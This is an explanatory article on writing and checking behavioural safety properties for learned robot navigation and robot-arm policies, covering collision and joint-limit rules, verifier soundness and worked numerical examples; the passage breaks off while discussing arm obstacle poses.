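# Behavioural safety properties for learned robot navigation and robot-arm motion

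## What does it mean to verify a learned robot policy?

A behavioural safety property is a rule about what a robot's controller must or must not do in a stated class of situations. For example, the robot must never turn left when an obstacle is close on its left. Researchers write such rules for controllers that are trained rather than programmed by hand. In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters so that it collects more reward over time. The trained network is a policy, a function that maps what the robot senses to its next action. Even a small policy has several hundred parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them what the robot will do in front of a wall.

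Verifying a policy means proving that it obeys a rule on every input in a stated set, or finding a specific input on which it breaks the rule. The idea comes from software and hardware engineering, where formal verification has long meant proving that a program meets a precise specification.

### Two robot tasks

The first task is mapless navigation, in which a wheeled robot has to reach a target using only a few distance readings from its own laser scanner and the target's position relative to itself. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies this task on the TurtleBot3, a research robot less than 20 centimetres across. Seven laser beams, 30 degrees apart, cover the half-circle in front of the robot and measure distances of up to one metre. The policy is a neural network that takes nine inputs, which are the seven laser readings and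 the angle and distance to the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and three outputs, one per action: move 5 centimetres forward, turn 30 degrees left on the spot, or turn 30 degrees right on the spot.

Set-ups vary between papers. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021) gave the same robot eleven beams plus the direction of the target. The robot drives at a constant speed, and the network chooses only whether to turn left or right at 90 degrees per second or go straight.

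The second task is also from their paper. A Panda, a commercial robot arm, has to reach a point in space by turning its joints in small steps. The network has nine inputs, six for the joint angles and three for the target's coordinates. It has twelve outputs, two for each joint, which stand for turning it 2 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise. No input describes an obstacle, so a property of this policy can concern the arm's posture and the target but not a person standing next to the arm.

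In both tasks, each output is a score for one action, and the robot carries out the action with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Some training algorithms instead produce policies that output a probability for each action and choose the action at random according to those probabilities. Amir and colleagues trained two-thirds of their policies with such algorithms, then treated them as deterministic for the check. As they point out, the check can show that such a policy may take a bad action, but not how likely it is to do so.

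Other policies output velocities. In *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017) used a network that takes ten laser readings, the robot's previous forward and turning velocities, and the target's distance and angle, and returns the next pair of velocities. Forward speed ranges from 0 to 0.5 metres per second, and the turn rate is at most 1 radian per second in either direction. A rule for such a network can limit the output to a range, for instance by requiring forward speed to stay below 0.1 metres per second whenever something is close ahead. For a network that scores actions, the natural rule is a comparison, called an action-ranking condition, which might require "forward" to score lower than some other action. Most of the properties in this field have that form.

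### What test runs leave open

Researchers normally judge a policy by its success rate, which is the share of test runs in which the robot reaches its target, and its total reward, which is the sum of the points it collects on the way. Both depend on which situations came up in the runs.

A policy can collide occasionally with little effect on its average reward. In the navigation work of Amir and colleagues, the robot earns three points for each unit of distance it moves closer to the target, loses 0.001 at every step, and receives a final +1 for arriving or −1 for colliding. Suppose a policy collides at the end of one run in a hundred, where it would otherwise have arrived. Its average reward drops by about 0.02, which is less than the change from placing the targets slightly nearer or farther away.

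Robot tests usually have too few trials to measure a success rate precisely or reveal rare faults. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that robot manipulation tests usually have 10 to 60 trials. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), it takes about 100 real runs to estimate a single success rate to within ten percentage points. Even then, a fault that occurs on average once in a thousand runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing. Simulators allow many more runs, but a hand-written program then has to check whether each run succeeded. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes one such program that marks a bottle-shaking task as successful when the robot has only lifted the bottle 3 centimetres off the table.

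More runs in the same surroundings would not settle the matter either. Tai and colleagues trained two policies in two different simulated rooms. Both completed a simulated test course without a collision, but in preliminary real-world trials one of them could not finish the task. Corsi and colleagues recorded the states that came up in 10,000 episodes of CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, and compared them with the inputs on which a policy broke a safety property. The policy failed on inputs that rarely occur. A robot may never meet a rare input, such as an I-beam or a stairwell, in which case the failure is harmless, but a new building may make that input common.

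 A policy that trained among plain walls may never have received the readings that a steel column or an open stairwell produces.

The clearest evidence comes from Amir and colleagues, who collected 780 navigation policies, each with a success rate of at least 96% during training. They used a verifier to check each policy for any sensor reading on which the robot has an obstacle close ahead (or slightly to one side) and room to turn away, but still drives forward. The verifier found such a reading for 752 of the 780 policies, and trials on a physical robot confirmed that flagged policies misbehave. A 96% success rate is therefore almost no evidence that such inputs are absent. The result doesn't show that the 752 policies crash often, because a single bad input among all possible combinations of readings is enough to fail the check.

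### Preconditions, postconditions and verdicts

A verifier replaces the sample of runs with a statement about a whole set of inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form:

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

Here f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The precondition is that the input lies in X, which is usually a box defined by one interval per input. The postcondition is that the output lies in Y. The verifier returns "holds", "violated" or, in some cases, "unknown". A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y.

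*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which only searches for counterexamples. Falsification is a good way to find bugs, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the terms concrete. Let its two inputs be a, the free distance ahead, and r, the free distance to the right, both in metres. The hidden layer computes two sums and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU (rectified linear unit):

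h₁ = max(0, a + r − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, r − a)

The score for "forward" is h₁ and the score for "turn right" is h₂. The policy looks sensible in the following two cases. In open space, with a = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the scores are 1.2 and 0, so the robot drives forward. With a wall at a = 0.1 and r still at 0.8, the scores are 0.4 and 0.7, so the robot turns right.

Suppose a property has the precondition that a lies between 0 and 0.3 and r between 0.5 and 1, meaning that something is close ahead and the right side is free. Its postcondition is that "turn right" scores higher than "forward". This property is false. A counterexample is a = 0.3 and r = 0.6, where "forward" scores 0.4 and "turn right" scores 0.3, so the robot drives at the wall. A tester might miss this by trying a = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, each with r = 0.5, 0.75 and 1, because all nine inputs pass. For every input that meets the precondition,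 the score for "turn right" minus the score for "forward" is 0.5 − 2a, which is zero at a = 0.25 and negative above it, whatever the value of r.

If we narrow the precondition to a ≤ 0.2, the lead never falls below 0.1, so the property holds. This conclusion covers infinitely many inputs, and no number of test runs could have established it.

Real policies are too large to check by hand with algebra, and the programs that check them vary in reliability. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "holds". The nine-point test, used as a verifier, is unsound because it would have returned "holds" for the box that reaches to 0.3. A verifier is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is correct.

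A verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose it computes the range of each score separately over the smaller box, where the property holds. "Forward" lies between 0 and 0.7, and "turn right" between 0.3 and 1. The ranges overlap, so the verifier must return "unknown". Both ranges are exact, so better arithmetic would not help. They overlap because their extremes come from different inputs. "Forward" reaches 0.7 only where "turn right" scores 0.8, and "turn right" falls to 0.3 only where "forward" scores 0.2. Corsi and colleagues designed their verifier, ProVe, to address this problem by cutting the box into smaller boxes until the ranges separate.

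On real networks, the two kinds of error can differ greatly in size. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) measured how far one network output varies over a given box. The true width was about 0.0091. Neurify, a formal verifier, gave a guaranteed width of 11, more than a thousand times too large. An estimate from 20 sampled points gave 0.0063, which is too small and can therefore miss an input that breaks the property. Underestimating the range is worse for a safety argument because it can produce a false "holds" that certifies a faulty robot for use, whereas an "unknown" takes more computing time.

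Papers differ on these definitions. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts a spurious counterexample as a failure of soundness, whereas Liu and colleagues count it as a failure of completeness. Whichever definition is used, a proof usually concerns the network as a mathematical function, while the robot's computer works with rounded numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a guarantee for the mathematical function need not hold for the network as the computer runs it.

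### One decision or many

The toy property concerns a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call checking this kind of property step-wise verification. It checks whether the policy picks a wrong action on any input in the set, but not what happens afterwards. Multi-step verification starts from a set of initial states and checks whether any sequence of decisions, together with the robot's motion between them, can end in a collision or some other failure. It therefore needs a model of how the robot moves and how its readings change, and the computation grows quickly with the number of steps. Step-wise tools are more mature, but they can miss failures that no single decision reveals, such as a robot that alternates between turning right and left forever, never hitting anything but never reaching its goal.

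### Two opposite meanings of SAT

Verifiers often report results as SAT (satisfiable) or UNSAT (unsatisfiable), terms from logic solvers, but papers on robot policies use these terms in opposite senses. In the 2021 paper by Corsi and colleagues, SAT means that the policy respects the property, whereas in the paper by Amir and colleagues, which Corsi co-wrote, it means that the policy violates the property.

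The reversal arises because the second group's postcondition describes the behaviour they do not want, and the solver searches for an input that produces it. To check that the output of a small example network always stays below 7, they enter the condition "at least 7". The solver finds an input with output 22 and returns SAT, so the desired property is false. Similarly, the postcondition in their collision queries is that "forward" outscores both turns. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) follows the same convention. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues uses both conventions. In its definition, the postcondition encodes unsafe actions, but in its navigation example, the postcondition states the required behaviour, that a turn must outscore "forward".

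Mixing up the conventions inverts the result. Under the 2021 meaning of SAT, the 752 faulty policies would count as safe. From here on, the postcondition always states the required behaviour, and the verdicts are "holds" and "violated".

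## How are collision avoidance and rational action choice written as properties of a navigation policy?

To check that a robot never turns towards a close obstacle, an engineer has to decide which readings count as close and what the network's outputs must look like on those readings. The usual template limits every input to an interval and draws a conclusion about one output:

if x₀ ∈ [a₀, b₀] and … and xₙ ∈ [aₙ, bₙ], then yⱼ ∈ [c, d]

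The "if" part is the precondition and the "then" part is the postcondition. This template works well when an output has a physical meaning of its own. Corsi and colleagues give a motor's speed limit as an example.

### Why scores need a comparison

An action score has no such meaning. If someone adds 100 to all the scores of a navigation policy, the robot behaves exactly as before, because the same action still has the highest score. But a rule requiring the score for "left" to stay between 0 and 1 would now be violated, even if it held before. The scale of the scores also depends on how the network was trained. In the policies of Amir and colleagues, the typical gap between the best and second-best score differs by a factor of more than 100 between training algorithms.

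An interval also fails within a single network. Suppose "right" scores between 2 and 3 over some box of inputs. A score of 3 is harmless on an input where "left" scores 4, while a score of 2 sends the robot to the right on an input where "left" scores 1. What matters is which score is higher on the same input, so Corsi and colleagues replace the interval with an action-ranking condition:

if x₀ ∈ [a₀, b₀] and … and xₙ ∈ [aₙ, bₙ], then yⱼ > yᵢ

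An engineer can fit a comparison into the older template by adding a network output that computes yⱼ − yᵢ and requiring that output to be positive. Corsi and colleagues object that this requires modifying the network by hand and adds work to the verification.

Which template fits depends on the policy, not the robot. In *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021) trained two kinds of policy for the same small boat, which has two propellers and has to reach targets among obstacles on moving water. One policy scores seven steering actions, and the other sets the two motors directly. They checked relations between outputs for the first and output values for the second.

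### Where a distance threshold comes from

Corsi and colleagues illustrate the ranking condition with a simplified robot that measures its distance from obstacles in four directions. Each input runs from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for one metre or more. Input x₀ is the distance on the right and x₁ the distance on the left. There are two outputs, y₀ for turning right and y₁ for turning left. The rule in words is that if an obstacle is close on the right and the other directions are free, the robot must turn left. In symbols:

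if x₀ ∈ [0, 0.07] and x₁, x₂, x₃ ∈ (0.07, 1], then y₀ < y₁

A reading of 0.05 on the right and 0.6 everywhere else satisfies this precondition. If the policy scores "right" at 1.2 and "left" at 1.5 on that input, it obeys the rule. If the two scores are swapped, the reading is a counterexample.

The threshold of 0.07, or 7 centimetres, is the smallest distance measured on the robot at which it can still avoid a collision by turning the other way while moving at top speed. A rough calculation shows how this distance depends on speed and turning rate. A robot that drives at speed v while turning at rate ω follows a circle of radius v/ω. If it heads straight at a wall and starts to turn, it advances by one radius before it runs parallel to the wall. At 0.1 metres per second and 90 degrees per second (1.57 radians per second), the radius is about 6.4 centimetres. At 0.2 metres per second and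 the same turning rate, it is 12.7 centimetres. The engineer then has to add room for the robot's body and for the distance it covers before the turn begins.

A threshold set for top speed is also large enough for every lower speed. This example has to assume top speed because speed is not one of the network's inputs, so the precondition cannot distinguish a slow robot from a fast one. As a result, a slow robot has to turn earlier than necessary.

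The same 7-centimetre threshold determines whether a side counts as free. An obstacle 8 centimetres to the left is outside the threshold, so the rule still requires a left turn. If there are obstacles within 7 centimetres on both sides, the input does not meet the precondition and the rule does not apply.

### "Never" and "always"

"Never choose action k" means that on every input in the precondition, at least one other action scores higher than k. "Always choose action k" means that k scores higher than every other action on all of those inputs. If the policy has only two actions, "never turn right" is the same rule as "always turn left". With three or more, the rules differ because ruling out one action still leaves several to choose from.

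To check either rule, a verifier searches for an input that makes the opposite true:

| Rule | Required on every input in the precondition | What the verifier searches for |
|---|---|---|
| Never k | yₖ < yᵢ for at least one other action i | an input where yₖ ≥ yᵢ for every other action i |
| Always k | yₖ > yᵢ for every other action i | an input where yᵢ ≥ yₖ for at least one other action i |

Negating a rule swaps "at least one" and "every", which changes the search for a counterexample. For a robot with the actions left, straight and right, a counterexample to "never left" has to satisfy two inequalities at once, with "left" scoring at least as high as both "straight" and "right". The search for a counterexample to "always straight" splits into two independent searches, one for an input where "left" scores at least as high as "straight" and one for an input where "right" does. Finding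 such an input in either search refutes the rule.

An "always" property is more demanding than a "never" property. If a policy always goes straight for inputs in some box, it also never turns left or right there. A policy that never turns left can still choose between going straight and turning right, for example according to where the target is.

A policy obeys the rule "never left" exactly when "left" scores below at least one other action. Requiring "left" to score below all other actions is too strong. Suppose an obstacle is close on the left and the policy scores "straight" at 0.9, "left" at 0.3 and "right" at 0.1. The robot goes straight, so it obeys the rule, but the stronger condition is violated because "left" scores higher than "right". Both versions appear in the paper by Corsi and colleagues. Their general description of the verifier requires the forbidden output to be lower than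 "the others", while their robot-arm rules require it to be lower than "at least one of the others". The stronger condition is still safe to rely on when the verdict is "holds", but it can raise false alarms.

Some rules forbid a group of actions. Of the seven steering actions in the boat of Marchesini and colleagues, three steer left, one goes forward and three steer right. A rule against steering left would require the best of the three left scores to be lower than the best of the other four:

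max(y₀, y₁, y₂) < max(y₃, y₄, y₅, y₆)

Three separate "never" rules, one for each left action, come to the same thing. If any left action wins, it breaks its own rule.

### Two published rule sets

For the TurtleBot3, Corsi and colleagues use both forms. Inputs x₀ to x₁₀ are the eleven laser readings and x₁₁ is the direction of the target, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There are three rules:

- If the target is in front and the laser detects no obstacle, go straight.
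- If there is an obstacle close to the left, never turn left.
- If there is an obstacle close to the right, never turn right.

The first property is an "always" rule. When all eleven readings indicate free space and x₁₁ indicates that the target is straight ahead, "straight" must outscore both turns. The other two are "never" rules. For example, when the readings on the left are small because of an obstacle there, "left" must score lower than "straight" or lower than "right". This precondition can leave the target's direction open.

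Only the two "never" rules are safety rules in the ordinary sense. This robot drives at constant speed and cannot stop, so turning left beside an obstacle on its left takes it towards that obstacle. If the policy breaks the first rule, the robot turns away from a target it could have driven to, with nothing nearby to hit. This only wastes time, so the rule is better described as one of rational choice. Corsi and colleagues present all three rules, without making this distinction, as behaviours a reliable robot must show to navigate without hitting walls. They also say that behavioural properties in general aim to ensure that the policy makes rational decisions. Readers of a list of violations from such a set should check which rule each one breaks.

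A larger set comes from Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*. They trained a simulated Robotnik Kairos, a wheeled robot that can also move sideways, and compared training in three increasingly difficult environments with training in the hardest one from the start. The network takes 51 laser readings from the full circle around the robot, plus the distance and angle of the target, and scores six actions. The five rules apply wherever the target is:

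- Θ₀: obstacle near on the left: go straight or turn right.
- Θ₁: obstacle near on the right: go straight or turn left.
- Θ₂: obstacles near on the left and in front: turn right.
- Θ₃: obstacles near on the right and in front: turn left.
- Θ₄: obstacles near on the left and on the right: go straight.

All five properties are safety rules because they deal with nearby obstacles. Θ₀ and Θ₁ each forbid one direction and leave the policy a choice between the others, so they are "never" rules. The other three each allow only one direction, so they are "always" rules. As worded, these three do not require that direction to be free of obstacles, so they contradict one another when there are obstacles on three sides. A later section discusses this problem.

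"Near" means a reading below 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. Marzari and colleagues write out Θ₀ in full:

if x₉, …, x₁₈ ∈ [0, 0.25) and all other readings ∈ [0, 1], then [y₃, y₄] < [y₀, y₁, y₂]

Translating the rule from words into symbols changes it in two ways. First, the precondition joins its conditions with "and", so all ten readings from x₉ to x₁₈ must be short at the same time. If the 51 beams are evenly spaced, they are about 7 degrees apart, and ten of them span more than 60 degrees. The box therefore describes a wall or a large object on the left. A table leg that shortens only two of the ten readings is also "an obstacle near to the left", but it lies outside the box. To cover every case in which at least one of the ten readings is short, an engineer needs ten boxes, each with one short reading and the other fifty unrestricted, and the verifier has to check all ten.

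The postcondition compares two groups of scores, and the notation allows two readings. Under the weaker reading, which is all that safe behaviour needs, the higher of y₃ and y₄ must be lower than the highest of y₀, y₁ and y₂. Under the stronger reading, both forbidden actions must score lower than all three permitted ones. A policy that gives "right" the highest score but ranks the forbidden "left" above the permitted "straight" passes under the weaker reading and fails under the stronger. The sixth output, y₅, does not appear in the formula, so the rule neither permits nor forbids that action.

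### Collisions within a single step

Amir and colleagues derive their collision rules from the robot's size and the length of its step. Their TurtleBot3 turns on the spot, so "forward" is the only action that can make it hit something. All three rules have the form "never forward". They differ only in which laser beam detects the obstacle:

| Input | Forward collision | Left collision | Right collision |
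|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 30° to the left | 0.2 to 1 | **0.135 to 0.185** | 0.2 to 1 |
| Reading straight ahead | **0.135 to 0.185** | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Reading 30° to the right | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | **0.135 to 0.185** |
| Other four readings | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Angle to the target | 0 to 1 (any) | 0 to 1 (any) | 0 to 1 (any) |
| Distance to the target | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |

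The laser beams reach one metre and readings are scaled from 0 to 1, so each reading is a distance in metres. The scanner sits in the middle of the robot, so the robot's body keeps every obstacle at least 0.135 away. The upper limit of 0.185 is this distance plus the step length of 5 centimetres, and is the smallest distance at which a forward step is still safe. A reading of 0.2 leaves enough room for all three actions. The minimum distance to the target excludes cases in which the robot has practically arrived.

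The required behaviour is the same in all three columns:

y_forward < y_left or y_forward < y_right

According to Amir and colleagues, a policy that breaks one of these rules collides within two steps at most.

The lower limit of 0.2 on the other readings means that the robot must have an escape direction. Otherwise, the verifier could return a counterexample from a dead end, from which an engineer would learn little about whether the policy would take a way out if there were one. Because of the limit, every counterexample is a case in which turning was clearly the better choice, so the rules cover rational choice as well as collisions.

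Amir and colleagues' verbal rule requires at least one direction in which the robot is not blocked. Their intervals are stricter, since all six remaining readings must be at least 0.2. This excludes the ordinary situation of facing a flat wall head-on at close range. At distance d from the wall, the beams 30 degrees to either side measure d/cos 30°, or about 1.15d. At 15 centimetres they read 0.173, which is below 0.2, so three beams are short and the input lies outside all three preconditions. A head-on wall satisfies the forward-collision precondition only between about 17.3 and 18.5 centimetres.

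A 5-centimetre step can carry the robot past that band. A robot 19 centimetres from a flat wall is outside the precondition, and after one step forward it is 14 centimetres away and outside it again. A policy could therefore satisfy all three rules and still drive the robot into the wall. To cover this case, an engineer can require free space on one side only and leave the beams next to the obstacle unrestricted. This takes two boxes, one for an escape to the left and one for an escape to the right.

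The queries that Amir and colleagues ran count a violation only when "forward" scores highest by more than a fixed margin. The margin is meant to make the comparison fair between their three training algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, which produce scores on different scales. For each algorithm, they recorded about 4,000 gaps between the highest and second-highest scores over 100 episodes and chose a margin larger than 75% of those gaps. The margins are 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO.

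This margin weakens the rule considerably. If "forward" beats both turns by 4 points in front of an obstacle, a PPO policy drives forward, but the query does not report a violation. In three-quarters of the recorded decisions, the winning action led by less than the margin. The 28 policies (out of 780) that passed all three collision checks may therefore still choose "forward" in front of an obstacle, with a lead smaller than the margin. Setting the margin to zero could raise the count of 752 faulty policies but not lower it.

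A robot that turns on the spot forever obeys all three collision rules. Amir and colleagues therefore also measure how cautious a policy is, with a score they call bravery. They limit the laser readings to values at which the robot can safely move forward, then use the verifier to check whether the policy can choose "forward" for any readings within those limits. The rule is again "never forward", but here an engineer wants it to fail. They vary the limits on the central reading in a binary search between 0.18 and 1 metre to find the distance at which the policy can first choose "forward". For two policies that had passed all their other checks, the distances were slightly over 0.42 metres and 0.88 metres. Since one suitable input is enough for "forward" to be possible, these figures do not show that the robot always advances when it has that much room.

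### Rules for policies that output speeds

The thresholds so far are fixed numbers, calculated for a top speed or for a step of known length. When a policy chooses its own speed, the safe distance can depend on that speed. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) write speed-dependent rules for two tasks in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, as the basis for a shield that corrects unsafe actions at run time.

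Their simpler task is Particle World, in which a point moves around a two-dimensional arena. Four sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle on the left, on the right, above and below. The network has one output for each direction, and the point moves in the direction with the highest output. The length of the step is that output multiplied by 0.055, and it must not exceed the distance measured in the same direction. For example, if "up" has the highest output, at 0.8, the point moves up 0.044 units. This step is allowed if there are 0.05 units free above, but it is a violation if there are only 0.04. The rule combines a ranking condition, which identifies the direction, with a limit on the highest output.

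In the mapless navigation task, the robot has seven laser beams, 30 degrees apart, and the policy outputs a forward speed and a turning speed that the robot carries out together. The rule for an obstacle straight ahead is:

0.015 × speed output ≤ front reading − 0.17

Corsi and colleagues write the opposite condition in their appendix, because the verifier searches for violations. The right-hand side is the free distance, found by subtracting 0.17 from the reading, and the left-hand side increases with speed. With a front reading of 0.18, the free distance is 0.01, so the highest permitted speed output is 0.01/0.015, or about 0.67. At 0.175 the limit is about 0.33, and at 0.17 the robot must stand still. A speed output of 1 requires a reading of at least 0.185, which is also the threshold Amir and colleagues use.

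The appendix gives no units for 0.17 and 0.015. The 0.015 probably converts an output into a step length, as the agent's linear speed of 0.055 does in Particle World. If so, 0.17 is most likely the room that the robot's body needs. If a reading of 1 stands for one metre, as in Amir and colleagues' work, 0.17 is 17 centimetres and 0.015 is 1.5 centimetres per decision.

This rule doesn't fit the interval template because the output limit depends on the input. With only intervals, an engineer would have to divide the range of readings into slices and give each slice one speed limit, set by its smallest reading. For readings between 0.175 and 0.18, that limit would be 0.33, although the rule allows 0.67 at 0.18. Thinner slices bring the limits closer to the rule but require more checks. A linear inequality in the reading and the speed output expresses the rule exactly.

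For readings below 0.17, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, so even a speed output of zero breaks the rule. At a reading of 0.16, for example, the speed output would have to be −0.67 or lower. Unless the robot can reverse, no policy can satisfy the rule at these readings, and a verifier will report violations that training cannot remove. The set of inputs to be checked should therefore begin at 0.17 for a robot that only drives forward.

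Four more rules apply the same speed limit to beams at the side, but only when the robot steers towards that side. Negative turn outputs mean left and positive ones mean right:

| Obstacle | Reading used | The speed limit applies when |
|---|---|---|
| In front | straight ahead | always |
| On the left | 60° to the left | turn output is below −0.2 |
| Slightly on the left | 30° to the left | turn output is below −0.15 |
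| On the right | 60° to the right | turn output is above 0.2 |
| Slightly on the right | 30° to the right | turn output is above 0.15 |

The policy can obey a side rule by slowing down or by turning less. Suppose the beam 60 degrees to the left reads 0.18. A speed output of 1 with a turn output of −0.3 breaks the rule, because the robot would travel 0.015, which is more than the free distance of 0.01. Reducing the speed output to 0.6 satisfies the rule, as does keeping the speed and changing the turn output to −0.1. The turning limit is tighter for the beams at 30 degrees, where an obstacle is closer to the robot's path.

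None of the side rules limits the robot's speed when it drives straight ahead. If only the beam 30 degrees to the left detects an obstacle, at a reading of 0.175, the five rules allow the robot to continue straight at full speed. The left-collision rule of Amir and colleagues forbids a step forward at the same reading, because they regard a collision as unavoidable given their robot's shape. Their robot covers 5 centimetres per step, probably more than three times as far as this one does per decision, but a shorter step only delays contact if the robot keeps going straight.

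Corsi and colleagues do not claim that their five rules prevent every collision. A robot that moves and turns at the same time can reach places that none of its beams has measured, and an obstacle may stand between two beams. At 20 centimetres from the scanner, the gap between beams set 30 degrees apart is about 10 centimetres, so both can miss a chair leg between them.

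## How are safety properties written for a robot arm?

A mobile robot's laser readings show where an obstacle is relative to its body, so an engineer can write an obstacle rule as a set of intervals on those readings. The Panda arm senses only its own joints and its target, so Corsi and colleagues wrote rules about joints turning past the end of their range, a danger its policy can detect.

### The joint-limit rules

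In the formulas below, x₀ to x₅ are the Panda's six joint angles and x₆ to x₈ are the target's coordinates, all scaled from 0 to 1. Of the twelve action scores, y₀ is for turning the first joint left and y₁ is for turning it right.

The real arm has seven joints. *Enhancing Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, 2022), which describes the same task in more detail, explains that the seventh is in the wrist and only matters for grasping, which the task leaves out. Each of the other six can turn from −120° to +120°.

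The rule in words is that when a joint is at one of its limits, the policy must not turn it further out, whatever the angles of the other joints and wherever the target is. The first joint reaches its left limit at x₀ = 1 and its right limit at x₀ = 0, so it needs two rules:

if x₀ = 1 and x₁, …, x₈ ∈ [0, 1], then y₀ < yₖ for at least one k other than 0

if x₀ = 0 and x₁, …, x₈ ∈ [0, 1], then y₁ < yₖ for at least one k other than 1

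Both are "never" rules. Each end of the range needs its own rule, because turning right is forbidden at the right limit but may be necessary at the left limit. Six joints with two limits each give twelve rules.

Suppose the first joint is at its left limit and the policy scores "turn left" at 2.1. If any of the other eleven actions scores 2.4, the arm takes an allowed action. If the best of the others scores only 1.9, the policy selects a left turn to 122°, past the limit, and the input is a counterexample. The rule applies wherever the target is, including further to the left, where a policy that has only learned to turn towards the target would break it.

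In their 2020 paper, Corsi and colleagues wrote the same rules with the other eight inputs strictly between 0 and 1. This excludes poses in which a second joint is also exactly at its limit, but that makes little difference because the network's outputs change continuously with its inputs. If the policy clearly breaks the rule at one of these poses, it also breaks it at nearby poses inside the range.

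Marchesini checked all twelve rules on two trained networks. He trained one with a standard algorithm and the other with two changes to the training. The first gradually reduced the weight of later rewards. The second replaced a quarter of the random exploratory moves with moves from a hand-written controller that turned a joint in the correct direction. Neither change targeted the joint limits. For each rule, he measured the violation rate, the share of the precondition's volume on which the policy breaks the rule. The average was 12.33% for the standard network and 0.12% for the modified one.

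The first average comes almost entirely from two rules. The standard network broke the rule for the first joint's right limit on 78.76% of the volume and the rule for the fourth joint's left limit on 68.33%. It broke each of the other ten rules on at most 0.31%. The average alone doesn't reveal that the policy fails in most situations at two particular limits. The comparison also used only one network of each kind, so the difference could be due to the training changes or to chance.

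### How the rotation step sets the precision

ProVe repeatedly cuts boxes into smaller ones, so it needs a smallest size at which to stop. For the TurtleBot3, Corsi and colleagues chose the precision of the laser scanner. For the arm, they chose the rotation step of 2 degrees, which is 1/120 of the joint's range, or about 0.0083 on the scale from 0 to 1.

This works because a joint that starts at −120° and moves only in 2-degree steps can stop at only 121 angles. The policy never makes a decision at an angle between them, so checking the joint angles more finely would add nothing.

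The step size also strongly affects the amount of computation needed. With one joint fixed at its limit, the other five can form 121⁵ poses, or about 26 billion. A 1-degree step would raise this to 241⁵, about 31 times as many. ProVe doesn't have to examine every pose, because it can often decide a large box at once, but the worst-case computation grows with the number of poses.

The argument depends on the joint starting on the 2-degree grid. A joint at 119° is not at its limit, so the rule for x₀ = 1 does not apply, yet one more step to the left takes it to 121°. Corsi and colleagues' verbal rule covers joints "close to" the limit, but the formula covers only the limit itself. An engineer can close this gap by replacing x₀ = 1 with every angle from which one step crosses the limit. These are the angles above 118°, or x₀ ∈ (0.9917, 1].

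The rotation step also does not determine how finely to divide the three target coordinates, which can take any value in the arm's workspace. One reasonable spacing is the distance at which the arm counts as having reached its target. Marchesini trained policies with tolerances between 5 centimetres and 1 millimetre, so this choice still leaves a wide range of spacings. Corsi (2023) points out in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a check down to the smallest size gives a complete answer only for the discretised inputs.

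### Why joint limits do not keep the arm clear of obstacles

A policy can satisfy all twelve rules and still push the arm's hand into a table or the arm's own base. The rules limit each joint separately, but collisions depend on the positions of the links, which several joints determine together.

A flat arm with two links shows the difficulty. The first link is 0.4 metres long and turns about a fixed base. The second is 0.3 metres long and turns about the end of the first. Let θ₁ be the angle of the first link from the x-axis and θ₂ the angle of the second link relative to the first, so that θ₂ = 0 means a straight arm. The x-coordinate of the tip is

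x = 0.4 cos θ₁ + 0.3 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

A wall stands at x = 0.6. The end of the first link never gets beyond x = 0.4, so the arm can only cross the wall with its tip.

With the first joint at 0°, the tip is at 0.4 + 0.3 cos θ₂. It crosses the wall when cos θ₂ is greater than 2/3, which means that the second joint is within about 48° of straight. With the first joint at 60°, the first link contributes only 0.2 and the second at most 0.3, so the tip never gets beyond 0.5. The same calculation for other angles gives the following ranges:

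| First joint | Second joint angles at which the tip is past the wall |
|---|---|
| 0° | −48.2° to 48.2° |
| 20° | −61.7° to 21.7° |
| 40° | −51.9° to −28.1° |
| 60° | none |

The unsafe range shifts and shrinks as the first joint turns, and it disappears at about 41.4°, so no box of joint angles has this shape. The poses (0°, 40°) and (40°, −40°) are both past the wall, but any box that contains them also contains (40°, 40°), where the tip is 24 centimetres short of the wall.

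The smallest box that contains every unsafe pose runs from −41.4° to 41.4° for the first joint and from −62.7° to 62.7° for the second. About 40% of this box is safe, so using it as a forbidden zone would rule out many harmless poses.

### Covering the unsafe set with boxes

A property has to describe the poses from which a particular action would take the arm through the wall. Suppose the arm moves in 2-degree steps and the action is to reduce θ₂ by one step. With the first joint at 0°, this action crosses the wall if θ₂ is between 48.2° and 50.2°. With the first joint at 20°, the unsafe range is between 21.7° and 23.7°. As the first joint moves from 0° to 20°, the unsafe range stays 2 degrees wide but shifts by more than 26 degrees.

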